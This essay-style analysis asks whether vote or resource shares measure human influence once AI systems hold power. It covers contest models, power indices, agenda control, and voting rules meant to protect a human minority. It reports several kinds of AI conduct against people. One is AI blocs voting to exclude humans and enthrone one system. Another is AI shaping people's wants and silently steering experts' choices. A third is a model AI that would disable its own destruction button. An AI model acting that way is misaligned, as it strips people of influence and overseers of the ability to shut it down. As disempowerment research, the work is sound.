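Repeated contests can have a similar effect more slowly. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the winner takes what the loser staked. Suppose people and the AI side each stake a tenth of their resources, so people stake 3 units and the AI side stakes 7. When the exponent m is 1, people neither gain nor lose on average, because a 30 percent chance of winning 7 balances a 70 percent chance of losing 3. At m = 2 they lose about 1.4 units per contest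 on average, and at m = 0.5 they gain about 1. An exponent above 1 therefore tends to turn a small disadvantage into a large one.

Victory may also improve the winner's odds in the next contest. Mehlum and Moene (2006), in *Fighting Against the Odds*, give control of the army and the police as examples of this advantage. They find that it can make unequal sides fight harder, since the loser may not get another chance. Similarly, in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, stronger partners can expel a side, so in both cases a side's present share is a poor guide to its later one.

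Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, uses the difference form to study how power accumulates when many players compete repeatedly. With two equal players, a small gain in power raises a player's chance of winning about 25 times as much as it does with 100 equal players. The incentive to keep up therefore weakens as the number of players grows, and beyond some number equality becomes unstable and a few players end up with most of the power. This result assumes that nobody intervenes. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that a system without a higher authority can last only if fighting is not too decisive and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive.

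### Where a small human share would still buy much

A small share of resources is most valuable where goods are divisible, property is secure and the economy has grown. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models human welfare as depending on people's share of resources multiplied by s, the productivity of those resources. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so afterwards they need a share of 1/s to be equally well off. If AI makes the resources people hold 20 times as productive, 5 percent is enough.

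However, total spending can hide shortages of particular goods. Suppose people have 10 percent of all income and AI systems have the rest. If people spend 30 percent of their income on land and energy and AI systems spend 60 percent of theirs, people get only about 5 percent of the land and energy. Mohseni mentions a related exception from the economics writer Noah Smith, which is that if energy can be turned into more computing power, AI systems might outbid people for basic necessities.

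Treating influence as proportional to resources is also reasonable when there are many small, separate contests and m is close to 1. If people have a 30 percent chance in each of 1,000 equal contests, they will almost certainly win between 25 and 35 percent of them. In a single contest for everything, the same chance leaves them with nothing 70 percent of the time. Under voting rules, by contrast, a bloc's Shapley–Shubik index equals its share of votes only on average over random quotas.

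People might win more than their share of contests by choosing where to compete. In the Colonel Blotto game, the subject of *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), two sides divide their resources among several contests. Suppose the AI side has 70 units, people have 30, and the side that commits more to a contest wins it. If the AI side puts 7 units into each of ten equal contests, people who spread their units evenly lose all ten, but people who put 7.5 units into each of four contests win those four. The AI side could prevent this if it knew which four they had chosen.

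A small share could also matter greatly if it included something AI systems needed and could not get elsewhere, such as a critical part of the chip supply. Mohseni shows that the suppliers must act together to benefit, because identical groups competing to sell the same input push its price down until none has any leverage. If only a few people control the input, the rest of humanity may gain nothing from it.

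The same small share would have no influence in a majority vote against a united AI side, or in a highly decisive conflict. It would be least secure if such a vote or conflict could determine who owns what. In Mohseni's model, an AI side that does not care about people will leave them the share they need only if that share is smaller than the fraction of its output it would lose without their cooperation plus the fraction they could destroy in a conflict. If people need 5 percent and the AI side would lose 10 percent of its output without them, an agreement is possible. If it would lose only 2 percent and people could not damage it, it has no reason to leave them the 5 percent they need.

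Law could protect people's property after that point, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that someone would still have to enforce the law. If the enforcers are AI systems, the safety of people's 5 percent depends on how willing those systems are to defend it.

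## Whether a power index measures real influence

Even when people and AI systems make decisions by voting, a power index reflects only the voting rule and an assumption about how members vote. Critics have attacked the indices on both counts for decades, mostly in arguments about the European Union and US elections. Some of their objections suggest that a bloc's share of the votes is a better guide to influence, while others apply equally to vote share. The human–AI figures below are again worked examples.

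### Preferences and procedure

Members with equal votes can have very unequal influence if some hold moderate views and others extreme ones. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, imagine a council of seven governments with one vote each, where five votes pass a proposal. The governments are numbered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. A standard index gives each government 1/7, because all 21 groups of five count equally. But governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could never pass a proposal without 5, because any change that suits both 4 and 6 also suits 5, which is free to vote for it.

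Only three of the 21 groups of five are made up of consecutive governments: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. When Garrett and Tsebelis count only these, the three governments in the middle each have a power index of 1/5, their neighbours 2/15, and the two at the ends 1/15. Their real-world example is Britain, which had as many votes in the Council of Ministers as Germany but often stood alone.

Influence also depends on procedure. Suppose the seven positions are evenly spaced and existing policy is at position 1. The European Commission, which wants more integration than any government, writes the proposal, and the governments can amend it only if they all agree. The Commission needs the votes of governments 3 to 7. Government 3 is two steps from existing policy, so it will accept any policy less than two steps beyond its own position. The Commission, which has no vote, can therefore move policy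 nearly four steps, to just short of position 5. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, conclude that no power index, however sophisticated, can take account of such procedures.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that a measure meant for writing constitutions deliberately leaves out preferences and treats the voting rule as an "empty shell". Governments change, and two countries that disagree about fishing, such as Britain and Spain, may agree about something else. The power a member gets from the rule alone is then a benchmark for judging how much its policy position relative to other members helps or hurts it.

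There is some evidence that preferences even out in the European Union. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) constructed three versions of the normalised Banzhaf index using evidence about the Council, and found that their averages converged towards the ordinary index. They concluded that no single ordering of the countries dominated. The preferences of people and AI systems might not vary as much. If many decisions depended on how much authority people should keep, people could be at the same end of the ordering every time.

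Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, offer a measure that can include preferences and strategy or leave them out. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have resulted if a member had acted or wanted differently. If x is the outcome and λᵢ is the policy that member i prefers, one version of the member's power in a particular situation is

∂x/∂λᵢ

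A member's influence can be measured by how far the outcome moves when the member's preferred policy shifts slightly, relative to the size of that shift. Averaging this over all the preferences members might have gives an index for the procedure as a whole. In a yes-or-no vote, where a member switches a vote instead of shifting a preference, the same method gives the Banzhaf or the Shapley–Shubik index, depending on how likely each combination of votes is.

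Suppose people have 40 of 100 votes, two AI blocs have 35 and 25, and they choose a policy between 0 and 1 by simple majority. Any two blocs have a majority, so the middle position wins. If people want 0.5 and the AI blocs want 0.2 and 0.9, a small change in what people want moves the outcome by the same amount, so their power is 1. If people want 0.1 and the AI blocs want 0.5 and 0.9, a small change in what people want has no effect, so their power is 0. They are still not a dummy, because the outcome would move to 0.7 if they came to want 0.7.

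If all three positions vary independently with the same distribution, people are in the middle a third of the time, so their average power is 1/3, the same as their Shapley–Shubik index. The index is reasonable when nobody knows where people will stand, but much too high if they are always at one end.

### Real votes are not coin tosses

The coin-toss assumption behind the Banzhaf index implies that large elections are much closer than small ones. With n voters, the typical percentage margin between two parties should be proportional to 1/√n. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so its margins should typically be about a sixth as large as Vermont's.

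Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this prediction on state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to n raised to some power. Coin tossing implies an exponent of −0.5, and an exponent of 0 would mean that size makes no difference. The best fit was −0.16. Margins also depended only weakly on size in elections to US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments. For all these elections combined, they put the exponent at roughly −0.1.

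The table shows what each pattern implies for two places that elect representatives to the same council, one with 100 times as many voters as the other.

| Pattern | Margin in the larger place, relative to the smaller | Council votes the larger place needs for its citizens to have equal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses (−0.5) | 10% | 10 times as many |
| US presidential elections (−0.16) | 48% | 48 times as many |
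| All the elections, roughly (−0.1) | 63% | 63 times as many |
| Margins unrelated to size (0) | 100% | 100 times as many |

Suppose one constituency has 100 times as many voters as another. If percentage margins of victory don't depend on a constituency's size, a single vote is 100 times less likely to decide the result in the larger one, which therefore needs 100 times as many council votes to give its citizens equal influence. Penrose's square-root proposal would give it only ten times as many. Gelman and colleagues conclude that allocating votes in proportion to population is basically fair, and that Banzhaf was wrong to think the Electoral College strongly favours voters in large states.

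They also showed why the coin-toss model fails. They adjusted each year's presidential results so that the country split evenly, then randomly assigned the congressional districts to imaginary states. The fitted exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. Real elections differ because national, regional and state-wide swings move many voters at once.

Defenders of the indices could answer that a constitution should not depend on voting data. Gelman and colleagues agree that it should ignore passing political patterns, and note that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes because its vote is far from the national average. But they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, a model can give every voter the same tendency to swing with their neighbours.

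These results are evidence against the idea that a tiny bloc can dominate a huge electorate. As the electorate grows from 10,000 to 100 million, the share of votes a bloc needs for a given level of influence falls 100-fold under the coin-toss model, but only about 2.5-fold if that share scales with electorate size to the power −0.1. The influence of a united AI bloc with 40 percent of the votes depends much less on the coin-toss assumption.

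Findings that a member is a dummy still hold fully, since they require only arithmetic. Gelman and colleagues themselves give the example of four members who have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes and decide by simple majority. The member with two votes can never change the result. Findings about the shares at which a human bloc's influence jumps hold for the same reason. One such share is a quarter of the votes against three equal AI blocs.

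The election data also provide little evidence about small bodies, where other evidence supports the indices. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which participants with blocs of votes traded support in online chat rooms. Two standard indices, unlike vote shares, reflected the participants' power. Leech found that, among large shareholders, the Banzhaf index fits expert judgments of control better than the Shapley–Shubik index does.

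### Measurement without theory

In 2003 the economist Max Albert called work on voting power "measurement without theory" and argued that political scientists can ignore it because it makes no testable claims about politics. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, replied with a prediction based on their earlier calculations. They had found that the Treaty of Nice's voting rule for a European Union of 27 members would sharply reduce the Council's power to act, in Coleman's sense, and they predicted that the Council would tend to get bogged down unless governments lowered the quota considerably.

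This is a weak test, because the prediction is vague and, as Felsenthal and Machover admit, might also follow from other theories. The enlarged Council kept passing laws under the Nice rule until 2014, mostly by consensus. Diplomats seem to have coped with the obstacle better than Felsenthal and Machover expected.

Albert also rejected the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are defined. With 20 voters, if every number of yes votes from 0 to 20 is equally likely, a unanimous yes and an even split each have a probability of 1/21. If instead each of the 1,048,576 combinations of votes is equally likely, the probability of an even split is about 18 percent, because it can arise in 184,756 ways, while that of a unanimous yes is about one in a million.

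Felsenthal and Machover think that anyone who knew nothing about the voters should treat every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. But this assumes that voters decide independently, as the Banzhaf index does, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index assumes they have something in common. Someone who knew nothing about the voters wouldn't know which assumption was right. The election data show that real voters usually do have something in common. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, similarly object that the results depend on how the analyst divides the future into equally likely states.

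Leech replies that a measure of voting power needs no probabilities. Every member has the right to vote either way, so one can count the situations in which a member could change the result. Leech also quotes Shapley and Shubik, Banzhaf and Coleman to show that none of them meant their measures to describe how real members behave. This is a fair defence of the count as a description of the rules, but it does not justify using the count to estimate how often a member will change the result. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that such an estimate depends on a statistical model of voting.

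*In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, a set of replies by Felsenthal, Machover and colleagues, includes what seems the best answer, from the philosopher Christian List. He compares power indices to indices of inequality. A measure of income inequality predicts nothing by itself, but social scientists need it to state and test theories that make predictions.

### Winning without being pivotal

A voter can get the desired result without having any power over it. Gelman gives the example of a committee in which 90 percent of the members vote yes and 10 percent vote no. Most members are satisfied, but none could have changed the result alone, and neither side needed to court them.

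In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lucky members get what they want because others happen to want it too. Barry dismissed Banzhaf's index as a gimmick, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that his own measure of decisiveness is exactly half the Banzhaf index.

Napel and Widgrén illustrate luck with four boys who decide how to spend their afternoons. The leader proposes an activity, and the other three accept or reject it by majority. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. If the brothers have similar tastes, the little brother will usually enjoy the afternoon more than the boys who voted. Luxembourg was in much the same position in the early Council because it often agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands. Napel and Widgrén reject a measure that Steunenberg and colleagues proposed in 1999 because it scores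 members by how close outcomes are to their wishes, so it can rate a dummy (a member with no influence on the outcome) as the most powerful.

People could be lucky, getting the outcomes they want without having any voting power. Suppose they hold 10 percent of the votes, three AI blocs hold 30 percent each, and a simple majority decides. People are then a dummy, meaning their own votes never change the result, but they always get their way because the AI blocs want what they want. Whether people have lost anything depends on why the AI systems agree with them. If the systems find out what people want and vote accordingly, people effectively control the AI votes too, because every vote changes when people change their minds.

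The AI systems might instead share people's goals without following people, perhaps because developers trained them on the values people held at the time. If people later changed their minds, that would have no effect. Voting records could not distinguish these cases until people changed their minds.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that people gain power when others are disposed to act with them, even if they do not control those others. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, disagree. To judge a voter's power, they hold the past fixed and ask what would have happened if that voter had voted differently. They compare the like-minded voter to a man who prays for rain only when it is forecast. Rain usually follows his prayers, but it would have come without them. By this test, people have no power over AI systems that merely share their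 goals.

It is less obvious that this amounts to disempowerment. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. People are dominated if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchised if they have no influence over how civilisation develops. People who always win but can never change a decision are disenfranchised, even if they like the results. They may also be dominated, since on one account domination requires only the ability to control others, even if no one uses it.

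The case against is that people might live well and would not be incapacitated, and that power over others is not always illegitimate. Bales mentions a basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, but with their consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the team.

The comparison is reassuring only if people, like the players, could withdraw their consent. If they could neither outvote the AI systems nor replace them, they would get what they want only as long as the systems' goals matched theirs. "Disempowerment" therefore seems the right word when the systems merely share people's goals, even if people are content, but it fits poorly when the systems reliably follow people's changing wishes and people can still replace them.

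### Agendas, persuasion and the threat to leave

Some sources of influence do not depend on votes. In an example from Napel and Widgrén, an agenda setter offers five voters a policy between 0 and 1, and the offer passes if four of them accept. Otherwise the policy stays at 0. If everyone's preferred policy is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, a small shift in what the agenda setter wants moves the outcome by 0.625 times as much on average, compared with 0.15 times for the same shift in what any one voter wants. An AI system that drafted every proposal would have this advantage even if people cast all the votes.

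Felsenthal and Machover suggest representing complicated procedures by combining several voting games. The simplest version here would add the agenda setter as a sixth member with a veto. The setter's Banzhaf index would be 3/16, only one and a half times each voter's 1/8. A veto represents the ability to block a policy but not the ability to choose which policy the others must accept or reject.

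Garrett and Tsebelis recount how the European Parliament, which had no votes in the Council, used its control of the agenda in 1989 to tighten exhaust standards for small cars. Most governments in the Council wanted weaker standards. The Parliament threatened to reject the law unless the Commission put stricter limits into the proposal, and the Commission gave way. The Council could amend the new text only unanimously, which was impossible because at least three governments agreed with the Parliament. Letting the law fail would have left car makers with a divided market, so a reluctant majority accepted the proposal.

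Persuasion lets one member use another's votes. Suppose people have 40 votes and two AI blocs have 30 each, giving each of the three a Banzhaf index of 1/2. If one AI bloc can persuade people to vote its way on half of all proposals, it decides all of those and half of the rest. Its influence rises to 3/4 and the other AI bloc's falls to 1/4, but the index calculated from the votes stays at 1/2 for all three. People could gain in the same way by persuading an AI bloc. But Bales notes that AI systems could also exercise power by shaping what people believe and want. People might then be satisfied with every outcome because AI systems had shaped their wants, even though they had little influence over it.

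A threat to leave can matter more than votes. In 1965 France stopped attending Council meetings in a dispute over funding and the planned extension of majority voting. It had four of the 17 votes and no veto, since the other five countries had 13 votes and needed only 12. But they did not want a Community without France. The dispute ended in 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise. Garrett and Tsebelis explain that proposals then needed the support of every government in practice. Luxembourg therefore gained an effective veto while its formal voting power was still zero.

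People could make a similar threat to withhold work, resources or cooperation, but it would be effective only while AI systems needed these things. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken this threat even if people kept all their votes.

### Which objections rescue the human share

The evidence from elections weakens the claim that the human share of votes or resources is a misleading measure of human influence. Where many people and AI systems vote separately and opinion moves in broad swings, shares may be a reasonable guide. Albert's objection that power indices are measurements without a theory of influence is a reason to distrust precise index values, but it also applies to shares.

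The objections about preferences, agendas, persuasion and threats to leave strengthen the claim, because all of these can raise or lower people's influence without changing their votes. People with 60 percent of the votes might do little more than approve what AI systems had drafted, while people with 10 percent might get their way because the AI systems could not manage without them. The share is even more misleading given Barry's distinction between luck and power, because people who got what they wanted only by luck could not tell from the outcomes that they had lost their influence.

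## Ways to track and protect human influence

Neither outcomes nor vote shares reliably show whether people are losing influence, so some researchers want to measure influence directly. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for RAND, a US policy research organisation, does this by tracking which groups can settle a decision. Other researchers have designed voting rules that would keep a minority from losing its influence, but each rule has a drawback. The human–AI figures below are again worked examples.

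### Decisive coalitions and the RAND metrics

In social choice theory, a decisive coalition is a group that settles the collective choice whenever its members agree. In a yes-or-no vote with a quota above half, the decisive coalitions are the winning coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They also identify three ways AI can erode human influence: institutions can remove people from decisions, they can admit AI systems to the deciding groups, and AI systems can control which options reach people.

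Suppose a committee of three people and two AI systems decides by simple majority, with one vote each. The table shows how changes in membership affect the metrics and the two power indices. Here, the distribution metric is the fraction of all possible coalitions that are decisive.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Size of minimal ones | Minimal ones: people only / mixed / AI only | Each person's Banzhaf | Each person's Shapley–Shubik |
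|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, two AI systems | 16 of 32 | 3 | 1 / 9 / 0 | 3/8 | 1/5 |
| One person leaves | 5 of 16 | 3 | 0 / 4 / 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Two AI systems join | 64 of 128 | 4 | 0 / 34 / 1 | 5/16 | 1/7 |
| An AI system replaces a person | 16 of 32 | 3 | 0 / 9 / 1 | 3/8 | 1/5 |

When an AI system replaces a person, neither index changes for the two people who remain. The composition of winning coalitions does change, because the people can no longer win without the AI systems, which can now win without them. The metric also identifies dummies exactly, because a dummy is a member who belongs to no minimal winning coalition.

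A voting body's composition does not show how likely the AI-only coalition is to form. If the three AI systems decide independently, that coalition is one of ten minimal winning coalitions and no more important than the others, but if they always vote together, the two people are dummies, meaning their votes can never change the outcome.

The committee would then have reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In social choice theory, a finite body has this structure if the members shared by any two decisive groups are also decisive, because taking these overlaps repeatedly leaves one smallest decisive group. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) calls such a body an oligarchy. *Fuzzy Arrovian Theorems when preferences are complete* (2021) proves that for any group, either that group or everyone outside it must also be decisive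 under a version of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. In a finite body, the smallest decisive group then has one member, a dictator.

Having only one minimal winning coalition isn't always bad for people. If a committee requires unanimity, that coalition includes everybody, and if one human decides alone, it consists of that person. The number of minimal winning coalitions therefore means little without knowing who is in them.

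Researchers already measure the size of minimal coalitions in blockchain organisations. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, cites a study of Uniswap, Lido, Aave and Compound in which the top three or four token holders could together decide almost every vote. Another study found that, for more than 14 percent of proposals, the balance of tokens shifted shortly before the decision, so occasional snapshots could miss the coalition that decided the vote.

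Nobody seems to have published similar figures on how many members of real decisive coalitions are people and how many are AI systems. Blockchain records show an account's holdings but not whether a person or an AI system controls it. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making, according to *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview with Boudreaux. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests treating a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. Researchers could then test the system against the standard criteria for voting rules, but this is also a first step.

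### Control of the agenda

The table would stay the same if an AI system without a vote decided what the committee voted on. Suppose three people choose among options A, B and C by majority. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An AI system that picks the two options on the ballot can therefore determine which option wins. The three people still cast all the votes, and each still has a Banzhaf index of 1/2.

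Analysts can detect this by applying the coalition metrics to options instead of votes. Any two people are decisive between the two options on the ballot, but every coalition that is decisive for the option left off has to include the AI system. Letting any two people add an option would remove that requirement, although the order of the votes could still determine the winner when preferences form a circle, as they do here.

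RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. A low override rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the advice is good or that people defer to the system. An experiment can distinguish the two by varying what the AI system recommends.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and then recommend a policy. For each of several judgment calls, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when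 they explained their choices.

The probability of a given choice was therefore 86 percent when the agent favoured it and 14 percent when it didn't, a difference of 72 percentage points. By a measure like Napel and Widgrén's, which tracks how outcomes respond to preferences, the agent had a great deal of influence even though it had no vote. The judgment calls had no clearly right answer, so specialists might defer less on questions where they could check the agent's advice.

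### Measuring power person by person

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from individuals instead of coalitions. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability C that the person would attain it, reduced for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the figure falls to 1 bit, because squaring gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably.

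The formula −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) combines individuals' power into a total, where I is each person's power in bits and ξ sets how much inequality counts against the total. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a total of 2 bits. If one has 1 bit and the other 5, the total is only 0.9, and even unlimited power for the stronger person would raise it no higher than 1. The total would therefore fall if a few owners of AI systems gained power while everyone else lost it, a change that treating people as one bloc hides.

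The measure also helps separate power from luck. It covers many possible goals, not only people's present ones, so it is high if AI systems would follow people who changed their minds and low if the systems merely happen to share people's present goals.

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to choose actions that tend to raise this aggregate over the long term. In their simple models, such a system often asks for confirmation before it acts and avoids offering more options than a person can handle. It usually lets people pause it, but it would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power than it gave people, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand.

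So far, the method works only in models small enough to calculate exactly. Its probabilities also come from the AI system's own model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. For now, coalition records are easier for outsiders to check.

### Human vetoes and minimum human presence

Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect depends heavily on how high the minimum is. Suppose a committee has three people and four AI systems with one vote each, and a proposal needs a majority that includes a minimum number of people.

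| People who must agree | Each person's Banzhaf index | Same, if the AI systems vote as a bloc | Proposals that pass if all vote separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0 | 50% |
| At least one | 33% | 12.5% | 49% |
| At least two | 41% | 25% | 38% |
| All three | 23% | 12.5% | 12% |

Requiring at least one of the three people to approve a proposal hardly changes anything when the AI systems vote separately. When they vote as a bloc, they need approval from only the most agreeable person. Requiring two people to approve gives each person the most influence. Requiring all three gives each person a veto, but if the AI systems vote separately, each person has less influence than with no rule at all, because another person has usually blocked the proposal already.

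If people have a veto, their influence no longer depends on their share of the votes. For example, under simple majority, a human bloc with 10 percent of the votes is a dummy against three independent AI blocs with 30 percent each. If every proposal also needs the human bloc's consent, that bloc's Banzhaf index rises to 1/2. The body's power to act falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so half of the proposals that would have passed now fail.

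This can be a serious drawback, as it was for the language models that missed mutual gains when they bargained under unanimity. Gafni cites two real cases in which members gave up vetoes to get more done. Amending the US Articles of Confederation required the consent of all 13 states, but the Constitution that replaced them needed only nine to take effect. European governments later moved many subjects from unanimity to qualified majority voting. Britain's Conservatives accepted this partly because other countries' vetoes were blocking the open markets they wanted.

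A veto can't take back authority already given, but a time limit can make up for this. Suppose people have 40 of 100 votes, and an AI system's authority lapses every year unless at least 61 votes renew it. People can then end that authority by withholding their votes. But any other group with 40 votes can end it too, even if people depend on the system's service.

A required human vote is useful only if the person exercises judgment. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government and questions whether it preserves accountability. The experiment with specialists gives some reason to doubt that it does. If reviewers nearly always approve what an AI system favours, a rule can ensure that every winning coalition includes a human without giving people much influence.

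### Supermajorities and square-root weights

A supermajority rule protects a shrinking human bloc only while everyone else's combined votes fall short of the quota. If people's share fell from 40 to 20 percent, keeping their veto would require raising the quota from just above 60 percent to just above 80 percent, and they would need enough votes to pass that change. Every AI bloc of the same size would also have a veto, so even a human majority might be unable to repeal a bad decision.

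Weighting votes by the square root of population, as Penrose proposed for a world assembly, reduces the advantage of size. In 2007 Poland proposed this system for the Council of the European Union. Germany, with 17 percent of the Union's population in 2003, would have had less than 10 percent of the votes. Researchers calculated that, with 27 countries, a quota of about 61.6 percent would give citizens of every country nearly equal voting power. The Union did not adopt the plan. The calculation also relies on the coin-toss model of voting, which real elections contradict.

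Square-root weights cannot change which of two united sides wins, because the larger side still has more votes. If people hold 10 units of resources and a single AI member holds 90, square-root weighting raises people's share of the votes from 10 to 25 percent, but their influence under simple majority stays at zero.

The result changes if many people hold those resources separately. If n members divide H units equally, their combined votes are

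n√(H/n) = √(nH)

If each member's votes equal the square root of its holdings, ten people with one unit each have ten votes in total and can outvote an AI member with 90 units, which has about 9.5. But if the AI member splits its holdings evenly between two accounts, its votes rise to about 13.4, so square-root weights require reliable identity checks.

### Random ballots and consensus lotteries

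A lottery can make influence exactly proportional to vote share. Under random ballot, every voter names an option and one randomly drawn ballot decides. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) defines a group's effective power as the probability of winning it can guarantee to any option it chooses. The table applies this measure to voting blocs. Under "first to get two", officials draw ballots until some option has two. The Borda method gives options points according to voters' rankings.

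| Human share | Simple majority | Borda | First to get two | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 3% | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 22% | 30% |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 35% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 70% |

Random ballot has no threshold at which people lose all their influence, but it also gives every fringe group a chance of winning. If 1 percent of voters favour a disastrous option in each of 100 decisions, the probability that such an option wins at least once is 63 percent. Voters also have no reason to vote for a compromise, even one that everybody ranks second.

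Heitzig and colleagues describe two methods that keep the proportional guarantee but encourage agreement. In the Nash Lottery, voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a computer finds the winning probabilities that maximise

Σ ln(Σ r·p)

The inner sum multiplies a voter's rating r of each option by that option's probability p of winning and adds the results, and the outer sum covers all voters. Suppose people are 40 percent of the voters, a united AI side is 60 percent, and each side gives its own favourite 100 and the other's favourite 0. If people's favourite wins with probability p, the average of the logarithms depends on 0.4 ln p + 0.6 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.4.

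A compromise added to the options is certain to win if people rate it at least 40 and the AI side rates it at least 60, because each side then values it at least as much as its chance of getting its favourite. People's 40 percent is useful here mainly as a fallback that makes compromise worthwhile for the AI side.

The other method, MaxParC, lets voters promise to support an option on condition that others do the same. A rating of 30 means the voter approves of the option if fewer than 30 percent of voters don't approve of it. Once approvals are settled, officials draw one ballot at random, and the winner is whichever option approved on that ballot has the most approval among all voters. If every voter gives a compromise a positive rating, it is certain to win. If the AI side withdraws its support, people who gave the compromise low ratings automatically withdraw theirs, and their ballots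 count for their own favourites again.

Proportional methods seem to lower average satisfaction moderately compared with majority methods. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, simulated more than 2.5 million decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for the least-liked option to 100 percent for the favourite. Satisfaction averaged about 67 percent under four common majority methods, 61 percent under the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, and 57 percent under random ballot. MaxParC relied less on chance than the Nash Lottery, with its most likely option having an average winning probability of 65 percent, compared with 53 percent.

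These results come from simulated voters, and Heitzig and colleagues recommend the methods only for frequent decisions that are not momentous. A proportional chance of winning would give humans little protection in a single irreversible decision about their authority. The methods would also be hard to adopt. In their experiment with real participants, many were willing to use MaxParC to divide money, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. An AI side with 60 percent of the votes would have the same reason to oppose adopting MaxParC.

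### Whether a protective rule can last

Members can use a voting rule to replace the rule itself. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no proposal to replace it can pass under it. In the basic model, members support whichever rule gives them their way more often. If each member is equally likely to want yes or no, independently of the others, and indifferent members might vote for a change, the only self-maintaining rules are dictatorship and two trivial ones: a rule that always does the opposite of what one member votes for, and a rule that rejects everything.

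A committee of two people and three AI systems (A, B and C) shows how majority rule could become dictatorship. The table gives the fraction of decisions in which each member gets its way.

| Rule | A | B | C | Each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| A decides if C votes yes, B if C votes no | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
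| A decides | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three AI systems gain by excluding people, and together they have enough votes to do it. A and B are then indifferent to the next rule and can pass it against C. Finally, A gains from becoming dictator, B loses, and C is indifferent. If C votes yes, A's own vote is enough to pass the change.

Gafni proves that majority rule among three members is self-maintaining if indifferent members always vote to keep the existing rule. In that case, the process stops once A, B and C share control. But people have already lost their influence by then, since they get their way only as often as a dummy, a voter whose vote never changes the result.

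The model leaves out several things that could protect people. Its members don't look ahead, so C doesn't foresee that excluding people could lead to its own exclusion. They also care only about winning, but when Gafni lets them value correct decisions too, large committees can be self-maintaining, because many voters together are more accurate than a few.

AI could weaken that protection. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three voters is right 65 percent of the time, and one among 101 voters is right about 98 percent of the time. If AI advice makes each voter right 95 percent of the time, a majority vote among just three is right 99 percent of the time, provided their errors remain independent. Gafni notes that better individual decisions could make a much smaller elite stable.

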